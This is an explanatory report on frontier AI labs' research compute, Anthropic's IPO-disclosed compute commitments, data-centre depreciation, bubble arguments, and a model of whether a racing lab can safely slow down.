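His best example was reasoning, which OpenAI had backed more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular. Reasoning was Tworek's own field, so OpenAI had supported one risky project of his before refusing another. The reasoning research soon faced deadlines too. By the autumn of 2024 it had produced a model called o1, and Fortune (2024) reported that relentless pressure to launch o1 and GPT-4o was straining OpenAI's research and safety teams.

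### Can Chen and the employees both be right?

They can, depending on what Chen means by "foundational" and "our compute". Research took roughly half of OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill in 2025, or 56% if research spending reached the $9 billion projection cited by Epoch AI. If final training runs used a tenth of the research budget, as they did in 2024, 45% to 51% of OpenAI's total compute was left for other research. So foundational work could have taken most of the compute only if the higher estimate was right and almost all of that other research counted as foundational.

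Chen's claim is much easier to believe if he meant most of the research compute. But Denain and Wu note that basic research is only one use of the compute that doesn't go to final runs. Testing whether a small improvement to ChatGPT's next model still works at a larger scale is useful research, but it has little in common with what Tworek wanted to do.

A hypothetical lab has 100,000 chips for research. Its 50 language-model projects get 1,800 chips each, and its 250 other projects get 40 each, which together is a tenth of the total. The chief research officer can truthfully say that the lab supports hundreds of exploratory projects, even though a researcher on one of them is right that 40 chips are too few to test the idea properly.

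OpenAI could settle much of this dispute with records it presumably already has. It would need to know, for each request, how much compute the researchers asked for and received, whether the project concerned language models, and when they expected a usable result. If approvals for long projects fell sharply after Gemini 3 or the code red, that would support the employees, but if OpenAI had refused the same share of such requests in 2022, that would favor Chen. An outside auditor could publish the totals without revealing the research ideas.

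Both accounts come from people with an interest in the answer. Ten employees are a small share of a company with about 500 researchers and thousands of other staff, and people whose projects lost funding are more likely to talk to a reporter. Chen has to recruit scientists who want freedom and reassure investors who want products.

OpenAI has since reported that its researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). AI agents now handle much of the troubleshooting that used to take up researchers' time. The increase is hard to reconcile with a decline in the amount of research. But agents make it easy to run thousands of variations on a familiar idea, and OpenAI says people still decide which results to pursue.

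### Sora and research off the main road

In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, to cut costs and free up compute, Quartz reports. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, and Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI for Science, both announced their departures on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). OpenAI said it was moving Weil's project into the groups that build its models, products and infrastructure.

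Sora is an awkward example of lost research because it was also a consumer product. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles and his colleagues describe a much longer-term aim of having copies of people carry out tasks in a simulated world and report back. When OpenAI shut the app, it gave up a product that had briefly topped Apple's App Store, and it may also have given up some of the money and attention that had supported the research.

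Shutting down Sora saved little compute for a company of OpenAI's size. Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year, which is less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Either the company was so short of chips that even this saving mattered, or it mainly wanted its people to concentrate on other products.

In his farewell, Peebles argued that research like Sora's needs insulation from a company's main product plans, and he thanked Altman, Chen and Pachocki for providing it. The Verge quotes him as saying that a research lab can thrive for long only by "cultivating entropy", and that Altman deeply understood this. People are usually polite when they leave, but Peebles, a former research leader, still credited OpenAI with the insulation its critics say it lacks. The closure shows more clearly that this insulation lasted about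 three years, counting from when Peebles joined in 2023.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The main complaint at Google DeepMind is about secrecy. Seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times, for *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company today publishing the 2017 transformer paper that underlies ChatGPT.

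Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that the new rules still let its teams contribute to wider research. Academic peer review alone can take longer than the six-month embargo, but at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, a typical frontier model would lose more than three quarters of its market share in that time.

The secrecy has been selective. In January 2026 DeepMind scientists published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of genetic mutations. In late 2025 Google Research, a separate part of the company, published *Nested Learning*, which proposes a new way to build models that keep learning. That is close to the subject Tworek couldn't get enough compute for at OpenAI, so Google's researchers were exploring it and publishing work their rivals could read during the race.

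Labs have a good commercial reason to be selective about what they publish. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer studied about 800,000 scientific papers by American companies. They found that companies did more research when they used the results in their own inventions, and less when rivals used them. A lab that can keep its findings secret for a while loses less to its rivals, so secrecy may help some research continue inside the company, although outsiders can't check it or build on it.

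Meta comes closest to simply cutting exploratory research. Its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, had published openly since 2013 and produced PyTorch, the software that much of the field uses to build models. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He had earlier said that Meta would use many of FAIR's ideas in its larger training runs.

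A few weeks later FAIR released speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. This suggests the lab had not given up on research without obvious profits, although the researchers must have done most of the work before the cuts. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, then left to start his own company. Meta was raising its spending on AI infrastructure at the time, so it must have had the money for 600 salaries. It seems to have preferred a smaller research staff that worked more closely with its product teams.

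### Papers, topics and chips

Paper counts were once a reasonable measure of industrial research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. This is good evidence that industry had a healthy interest in research before ChatGPT was released. Since then, a fall in a lab's papers could mean that it does less research or that it publishes less of what it does.

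Secrecy is easier to measure directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models' data, compute and effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stricter questions and newly scored companies may explain some of the drop. The index also covers facts about products, so a company could score poorly and still publish its scientific ideas.

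The range of AI research topics has narrowed too, but this began before the present race to sell chatbots. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, analysed the subjects of papers posted online and found that their variety had stopped growing several years earlier. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range than academic ones and received more citations. Deep learning was already drawing researchers because it worked better than the alternatives, and it suited companies with a lot of data and chips.

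Researchers can also crowd into the same topics without any commercial race. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics they covered as a group was almost 5% narrower. They tended to work on topics that already had plenty of data. The finding is about scientists who use AI rather than those who build it, but it suggests that powerful tools can narrow research even at universities.

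Academic researchers have far less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Princeton, a rich university, bought 300 H100s for research on language models in 2024. A university that had 300 H100s throughout those two years would have gone from about 1/340 of OpenAI's capacity to about 1/5,800. Even Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer that opened in 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, has well under 1% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of that year.

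Most academics work with far less than that. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that many had access to one to eight GPUs. Another team had trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that with careful engineering they could repeat the run on four GPUs in 18 days, using about a third of the GPU time.

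This gap may push academics towards unusual ideas that need little compute, but it makes their ideas harder to prove. Small runs can mislead, so a researcher with four GPUs usually needs a lab to test whether a new method will work at scale. If the labs are all improving similar models, a promising idea for a different kind of system may never get a proper test.

Labs have made the problem worse by competing for chips and people, but they didn't start it. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the share of new American PhDs in AI who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

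### What the big labs have made possible

A small share of a very large compute budget can still support a lot of exploration, and a researcher who feels like a second-class citizen at OpenAI today may have more compute than any professor. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If the company had devoted that half to research, and 1% of it to ideas outside language models, those projects would have had 8,700 H100-equivalents, more than the whole of Isambard-AI. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's entire lab had 600 GPUs.

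Large companies have also paid for slow research. DeepMind worked for years on predicting the shapes of proteins, and in 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system did so about as accurately as laboratory experiments. The project earned its leaders a share of a Nobel Prize. But it came before the race over chatbots, and DeepMind trained the final model on 128 of Google's processor cores in about eleven days, a tiny run by current standards. AlphaFold is therefore stronger evidence that a rich company can support slow research than that racing or huge amounts of compute help science.

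The mathematical results of 2026 are harder for the critics to explain. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in about six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than in the previous three decades. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces, even though the answer had no obvious customers.

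These results show that labs in intense competition will still spend compute on questions that aren't tied to a product. They also support Pachocki's judgement that language models still had much room to improve. A lab that focuses on one very general method may study fewer ideas about AI and still make discoveries in many other fields.

The labs do get something in return, because a famous proof is good advertising for a model's reasoning. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists complained that companies were treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that mathematicians want understanding and that a solution is only a proxy for it. A company racing for solutions has little reason to spend another year finding out why a proof works. Hill and Stein found something similar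 among biologists, who rushed the most celebrated problems and left other researchers to improve the work.

Some academics have benefited from the race. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. They used the results of billions of dollars of training without paying for that training. For a mathematician, a released model may do more to close the compute gap than a new university cluster would. It helps less if a researcher wants to invent a different kind of model, because that work requires direct access to chips.

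If the labs are neglecting important ideas, the harm will take a long time to appear, because exploratory research can take decades to prove useful. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, according to *Phil Bourne (1953-2026)* (2026), a tribute to one of the scientists who ran the database. Researchers had started the database in 1971 with seven structures and spent almost fifty years adding to it, often one difficult protein at a time, before DeepMind could use it.

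## How do compute contracts add to product pressure?

Racing leads labs to buy compute, and the bills then give them another reason to hurry. A lab owes much of the money however much its customers spend, so it needs products that will bring in enough by the time the payments are due. Anthropic's share-listing documents, first published on 26 October 2026 and amended three times in November, show this in unusual detail.

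### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The company admits in its IPO filing that it has underestimated its needs. Its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to spend a minimum amount "regardless of actual usage", as quoted by Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The amounts below for those three suppliers come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

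| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
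| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its contracts with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX deals are much easier to leave. From spring 2027, Anthropic could end them with three months' notice. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered everything.

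Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in buildings that other companies run for it. It commits to the building before the chips, which limits its losses if it has misjudged demand, because chips and related equipment make up most of the cost. But some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on fuel costs, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five years. If Anthropic gave up the chips when those leases ended, it would still owe 15 years of payments on such a site, so it has a strong reason to sign another chip contract.

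### Why the published totals differ

The first version of the prospectus left the total blank, and readers calculated their own. For example, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven large contracts, while other totals include capacity that Anthropic expects to buy but has not yet priced.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441bn | The 70% of Tully's seven contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
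| at least $475bn | Cloud purchases only, according to Kahn |
| $542–567bn | $417bn of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150bn for Google-designed chips in 2028–31, according to Forlini |
| $630bn | All seven of Tully's contracts |
| up to $750bn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases, according to Kahn |
| roughly $800bn | Mowshowitz's rounded total |
| $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total on 2 November for purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
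| $900.9bn | Anthropic's updated total on 10 November |

The higher totals mostly include more leases and more recent deals. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. It then added about $245 billion of obligations. Together, these come to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's total and not far below Anthropic's own, but the figures partly overlap, so the sum counts some obligations twice.

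Forlini's total is lower even though it includes the 2028–31 estimate, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's minimum purchases and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that date, so most of the contracts behind the $417 billion must have come later.

The $900.9 billion is the best figure for everything Anthropic has signed, but the company is not certain to pay all of it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total either involves termination rights or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. That leaves about $680 billion of firmer obligations.

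Anthropic's compute payments are also spread over almost two decades. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

### What customers have promised in return

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales. That is less than Anthropic sold in the second quarter, and about 4% of the minimum purchases it had then committed to make from its suppliers.

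Usage-based pricing has worked very well for Anthropic so far. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But customers who can increase their spending that quickly can presumably also reduce it quickly.

Anthropic tells investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline.

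Whether Anthropic can cover its costs over the next year depends on how fast it grows. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that it will take in $193.6 billion over the four quarters to September 2027 if it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, or $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in that quarter. After $70.7 billion of committed payments, Anthropic would have $123 billion left for everything else in the first case and $11 billion in the second. Its costs other than compute were about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a charge for matching donations. At that rate, it would fall about $12 billion short in the slower case, even if it signed no new compute contracts.

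The payments then rise to an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If Anthropic keeps earning about $1.70 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $200 billion of yearly revenue to support them, three times its current rate. Revenue would have to grow by almost half every year until 2029. It grew by that much in the third quarter alone, so the target isn't absurd, but one bad year could make Anthropic miss it.

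### From payment dates to product decisions

A lab that needs more revenue by a certain date could cut prices, but based on estimates from Demirer and colleagues, this would barely raise revenue in the short run. Anthropic could raise revenue more by releasing models that people use for new kinds of work or that attract customers from rivals.

Anthropic has to keep doing so for a long time. If most of its revenue continues to come from models no more than six months old, its ten-year contract with Amazon will span about twenty generations of models. Anthropic already owes money for the compute that the last generation will use, though nobody has designed those models yet.

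Anthropic is trying to shift some of the risk to customers by offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. This should reduce product pressure in the long run but adds to it in the short run, because customers will only sign for several years if they expect Anthropic's future models to be among the best.

Compute contracts may also make it harder to turn customers away. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. Cutting all of them off would have cost it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

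There are two reasons not to exaggerate this pressure. First, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then raised about $80 billion more by going public. Together, these would cover just over two years of its committed payments, even with no sales. Second, the prospectus explains why managers would want to hurry, but it doesn't show that Anthropic released any product early because a payment was due.

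A fixed contract could even help exploratory research in one respect. Once Anthropic owes the money for a block of chips whatever happens, the only cost of using them for an experiment is the sales it could have made with them. If sales disappoint, that cost falls to almost nothing. But disappointing sales would also leave the company short of cash for salaries, and its managers would probably want the researchers to work on something it could sell soon.

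Amodei seemed to have this danger in mind in December 2025, when he said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could meet its obligations if demand fell short. That plan calls for far less compute than the newsvendor rule recommends when a shortage costs more than a surplus. It should leave Anthropic short of compute most of the time, as it was in the third quarter. Anthropic's firm commitments have grown several-fold since he spoke, so it may no longer be planning around the 10th percentile.

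### OpenAI's larger promises

OpenAI has promised to spend more on compute than Anthropic, and less is known about the terms. In November 2025, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, when it expected yearly revenue of more than $280 billion.

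The two figures might cover different things, since a commitment can include options and announced plans as well as firm orders. If the $600 billion is for 2026 to 2030 and OpenAI spends the planned $50 billion in 2026, it would have to spend an average of almost $140 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two flat months are too few to establish a trend. But to reach its 2030 revenue target, it has to grow more than fivefold in about four years. It also starts from a weaker position than Anthropic. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion.

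OpenAI hasn't published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $1.4 trillion in spending it could cancel. If most of the spending was optional, OpenAI is under less pressure than that figure suggests. If most of it was firm, OpenAI needs new revenue even more urgently than Anthropic does.

### When does a data centre pay for itself?

The owner of a data centre has to recover what it spent before the machines become obsolete. In a typical year, the site must earn at least

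capital cost ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital.

The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders expect on money they could have invested elsewhere. The table applies a 10% cost of capital to the money that the owner of a $50 billion data centre hasn't yet recovered. Running costs are $1.2 billion a year, in line with Epoch's estimate for a one-gigawatt site.

| Yearly average | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
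|---|---|---|
| Capital cost ÷ useful life | $16.7bn | $8.3bn |
| Running costs | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Cost of capital | $3.3bn | $2.9bn |
| Revenue needed | $21.2bn | $12.4bn |

This calculation assumes the whole site becomes worthless when the chips do. If a fifth of the money goes to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the totals fall to $18.2 billion and $11.2 billion. Under either assumption, halving the life of the chips raises the revenue the site needs by more than 60%.

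Revenue here means the amount the owner must collect, typically as rent from a lab. The lab has to charge its own customers enough to cover that rent, its staff and its other costs.

A short chip life also makes delay more expensive. Suppose the site earns nothing for its first six months because the lab's new model is late. To earn the same total as it would have without the delay, it has to earn 20% more in each remaining year if the chips last three years, but 9% more if they last six.

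At the ratios in the table, the four big hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 alone, about $730 billion, would need to bring in about $310 billion a year if the chips last three years, or about $180 billion if they last six. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, but not all of the hyperscalers' spending went on AI, and the hyperscalers also earn money from AI through advertising and other cloud customers.

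### How long does a chip last?

Investors disagree about whether the useful life of AI chips is closer to three years or six. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by writing off chips too slowly when Nvidia releases better ones every year or so. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon had already shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, but Alphabet still uses six.

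CoreWeave, which also depreciates its chips over six years, has offered the best evidence that older chips hold their value. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in late 2025 that its Nvidia A100 chips, a model launched in 2020, were fully booked. When a contract for a batch of newer H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again for within 5% of the original price. But CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, and these rentals took place when AI chips were scarce, so they don't show what a five-year-old chip would earn in a slump.

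Both sides may be partly right, because a chip can keep working for six years and still earn most of its money early. Suppose each year's new hardware does 1.35 times as much work per dollar as the previous year's, and rents for old chips fall to match. In its sixth year, a chip would earn 22% of what it earned in its first. That would still cover its running costs, so its owner would have reason to keep using it. But its total rent over the six years would equal only 3.2 years of rent at the original rate.

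The owner of the $50 billion data centre would need about $22 billion of revenue in the first year and less than $5 billion in the sixth. The site would therefore face almost the same early pressure as one whose chips failed after three years, even though an accountant would be right to assume that its chips last six.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the companies that sell compute to Anthropic also give it money to buy more. Zinner describes two large arrangements:

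- Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and offered up to $20 billion more by 2030. Some of that depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets.
- Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in blocks of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

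These conditions create direct product pressure. Google's money is easiest to get when Anthropic's sales are strong, which is when Anthropic needs the money least. Amazon's terms reward Anthropic for expanding its compute capacity, and Anthropic then needs more customers to pay for that capacity.

Broadcom offers up to $42 billion of financing that Anthropic can use to pay rent on the equipment it leases from Broadcom. Other investors are also involved in the leases, and Forkast puts the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases at $71 billion. Companies created for the purpose borrow the money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, so the debt doesn't appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' resale value for some of these lenders, so it is effectively betting that the chips will hold their value, although how long chips last is disputed.

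Critics call such deals circular. If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud, Google reports $10 billion of sales without any outside customer having paid for AI. But the machines are real and do real work, and Google owns shares that may be worth far more than it paid. Google, Amazon and Broadcom are offering at most $77 billion in further financing, about a twelfth of Anthropic's commitments. Customers and other investors have to provide nearly all the rest.

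The bigger worry is that a supplier that finances its customers can lose both its money and its sales. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose both a major customer and the value of its Anthropic shares. Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of financing by the end of 2000. When many of those customers went bankrupt, Lucent lost both the loans and the orders.

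Suppliers can also come to depend on a lab without lending it anything. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. Anthropic says it wants to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX deals first, which would leave SpaceX needing a new tenant quickly.

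Suppliers seem to be more cautious about OpenAI. The Information reported that Broadcom would finance the production of OpenAI's chips only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more nervous about AI spending in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November drop to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

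None of the four big hyperscalers seems to have cut its spending plans in the following month. Microsoft spent less than expected in the third quarter, but before the worst of the sell-off it had said that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Anthropic reported slightly higher commitments on 10 November than it had eight days earlier.

Investors also remained willing to buy Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave an expected price of $70 to $78 on 17 November, but the company sold its shares at $83. They closed 17% higher on their first day, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

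A month is too short to conclude that the fall had no effect. Long contracts keep spending up for a while whatever the stock market does, because a company can't easily cancel chips and buildings it has already ordered. Weaker suppliers will probably be affected first. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all without it. The cloud company Lambda, for example, loses $34.9 billion of Anthropic's business if it can't secure the lease on a building. In October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies for tenants, so he was not a neutral observer, but if he was right, many of the smaller ones will struggle to build what they have sold.

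### A bubble, or a build-out that outlives its investors?

People who call the boom a bubble think companies are spending far more than AI will earn before the chips wear out, and that suppliers' financing hides the gap. Optimists reply that demand has grown faster than almost anybody expected and that labs are still short of compute. A third group thinks investors may well lose their money but the spending will still prove useful. Carlota Perez described this pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In her account, a financial frenzy pays for a new technology's infrastructure, a crash ruins many of the people who funded it, and the technology then spreads widely.

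Britain's railways are the usual example. Investors put large sums into railway companies in the 1840s, and the shares had lost well over half their value by 1850. The companies still built more than 6,000 miles of line from the plans Parliament approved in those years. American telecoms companies also laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed in the late 1990s. Several went bankrupt and most of the fibre sat unused for years, but it later carried cheap internet traffic.

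These cases show that an infrastructure boom can be bad for investors and good for everybody else. They don't show that AI will follow the same path, partly because people choose them because they ended in a crash. The hyperscalers spent heavily on ordinary cloud data centres in the 2010s and made a lot of money, but hardly anyone cites that as a precedent.

AI data centres also lose their value faster than railways or fibre networks. A railway line lasts for decades, and a fibre network can carry more traffic when its owner replaces the equipment at each end, which is cheap compared with the equipment in an AI data centre. If demand for AI collapsed for three years and then recovered, most of the chips would have lost most of their value. The buildings and grid connections would still be valuable, but they represent only about a fifth of a data centre's cost.

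Demand for AI compute also looks healthier than demand for fibre did before the telecoms crash. Much of that fibre had never carried any traffic, whereas Anthropic has been paying a premium because it can't get enough chips. This is good evidence that there isn't a glut in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because Anthropic uses most of the compute it rents for things other than serving paying customers, and that part of demand depends on investors continuing to fund the race.

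If there is a crash, the next owner of the machines should face less pressure. Suppose the first owner of the $50 billion data centre goes bankrupt and a buyer pays $15 billion for it, with three years of life left in the chips. On the same assumptions, the new owner needs about $7.2 billion of revenue a year, a third of what the first owner needed with three-year chips. It could charge much lower rents, and a university or a small lab might be able to afford a useful number of chips. Labs that had signed ten-year contracts at the old prices would still be paying those prices.

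## Can a lab slow down without losing?

A new lab can stay out of the product race for a few years if it finds patient investors. An established lab that slows down alone will probably fall behind its rivals without making the industry much slower or safer. A limit on every lab's speed would achieve far more, but the companies haven't agreed to one, and some critics think it would do harm or be impossible to enforce.

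### Companies that begin without a product

A founder can avoid the pressure of compute contracts and release dates by starting a company without them. Ilya Sutskever did this in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, when he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

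Other well-known researchers have since raised large sums too. The table relies on company announcements and press reports from the dates shown.

| Company | Founder | Money | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | $3bn by April 2025 | None by November 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | $2bn in July 2025 | A service for customising models, from October 2025 |
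| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | $1.03bn in March 2026 | None when it raised the money |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $1.1bn in April 2026 | None when it raised the money |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI | Sought $500m to $1bn in January 2026 | None when it sought the money |

LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. AMI Labs works on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, and its chief executive has warned that commercial uses could take years. LeCun has kept publishing, and in March 2026 he and outside colleagues described LeWorldModel, a small world model that trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Tworek started Core Automation after OpenAI turned down his requests for more compute.

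Murati's company began selling a product less than eight months after its launch, though she had never promised to avoid products. By November 2025, SSI had gone 17 months without selling a product, as it had promised, but it had published almost nothing, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this approach was working. It runs its experiments on Google's chips and hasn't said how many it has.

A company without products still has to compete for people. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, it hired Gross.

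The founders may also change their minds. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI might release something earlier than planned, either because superintelligence takes longer than expected or because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. OpenAI made a similar change while he was there.

### Are good ideas scarcer than chips?

Sutskever's opinion about compute has changed twice. In 2016 he thought the field mainly lacked ideas, and by mid-2017 he attributed nearly all progress to big experiments. In the interview with Patel he argued that ideas had again become the main limit.

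He said that between 2020 and 2025, labs could improve their models predictably by adding compute and data, which made scaling a safe way to spend money. But the supply of training text is limited, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models. He thought they still learned far less from each example than people do, and that fixing this would take a new idea.

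He also argued that a small lab could find one, because early tests of important ideas have often needed little compute. Google's researchers trained the first transformers on a single machine with eight GPUs. He thinks the big labs' budgets are less daunting than they look, because so much of the money goes to serving customers and building product features.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If SSI spent its whole $3 billion on compute over three years, it would have $1 billion a year, about an eighth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. But OpenAI spreads its budget over about 300 projects, an average of $27 million each. With SSI's budget, a lab pursuing ten ideas could spend $100 million a year on each.

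The usual reply is that a cheap test isn't enough, because small runs can mislead. If a small lab publishes a good idea, a richer lab could also get most of the benefit, much as OpenAI used Google's transformer to build ChatGPT. SSI therefore has a good reason to stay silent.

Sutskever's doubts about scale look weaker since the mathematical results of 2026. But the big labs were improving their methods as well as buying chips, so the results don't show that scale alone was enough.

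### A model of three racing labs

Most frontier labs already have customers, contracts and rivals, so they can't start again. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines what would happen if such a lab slowed down. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

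Each lab always gives 5% of its compute to safety research, chooses how much to give to capability research, and leaves the rest to its customers. The period lasts 18 months if the lab puts half of its compute into capability research and 22 months if it puts in a quarter. Its total compute doubles every six months in both cases.

A catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, could happen at any time. The danger rises with the capability of the models in use and the speed at which labs train stronger ones, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore reaches each dangerous stage better prepared but spends longer there. In Gan's main example, the better preparation outweighs the longer exposure.

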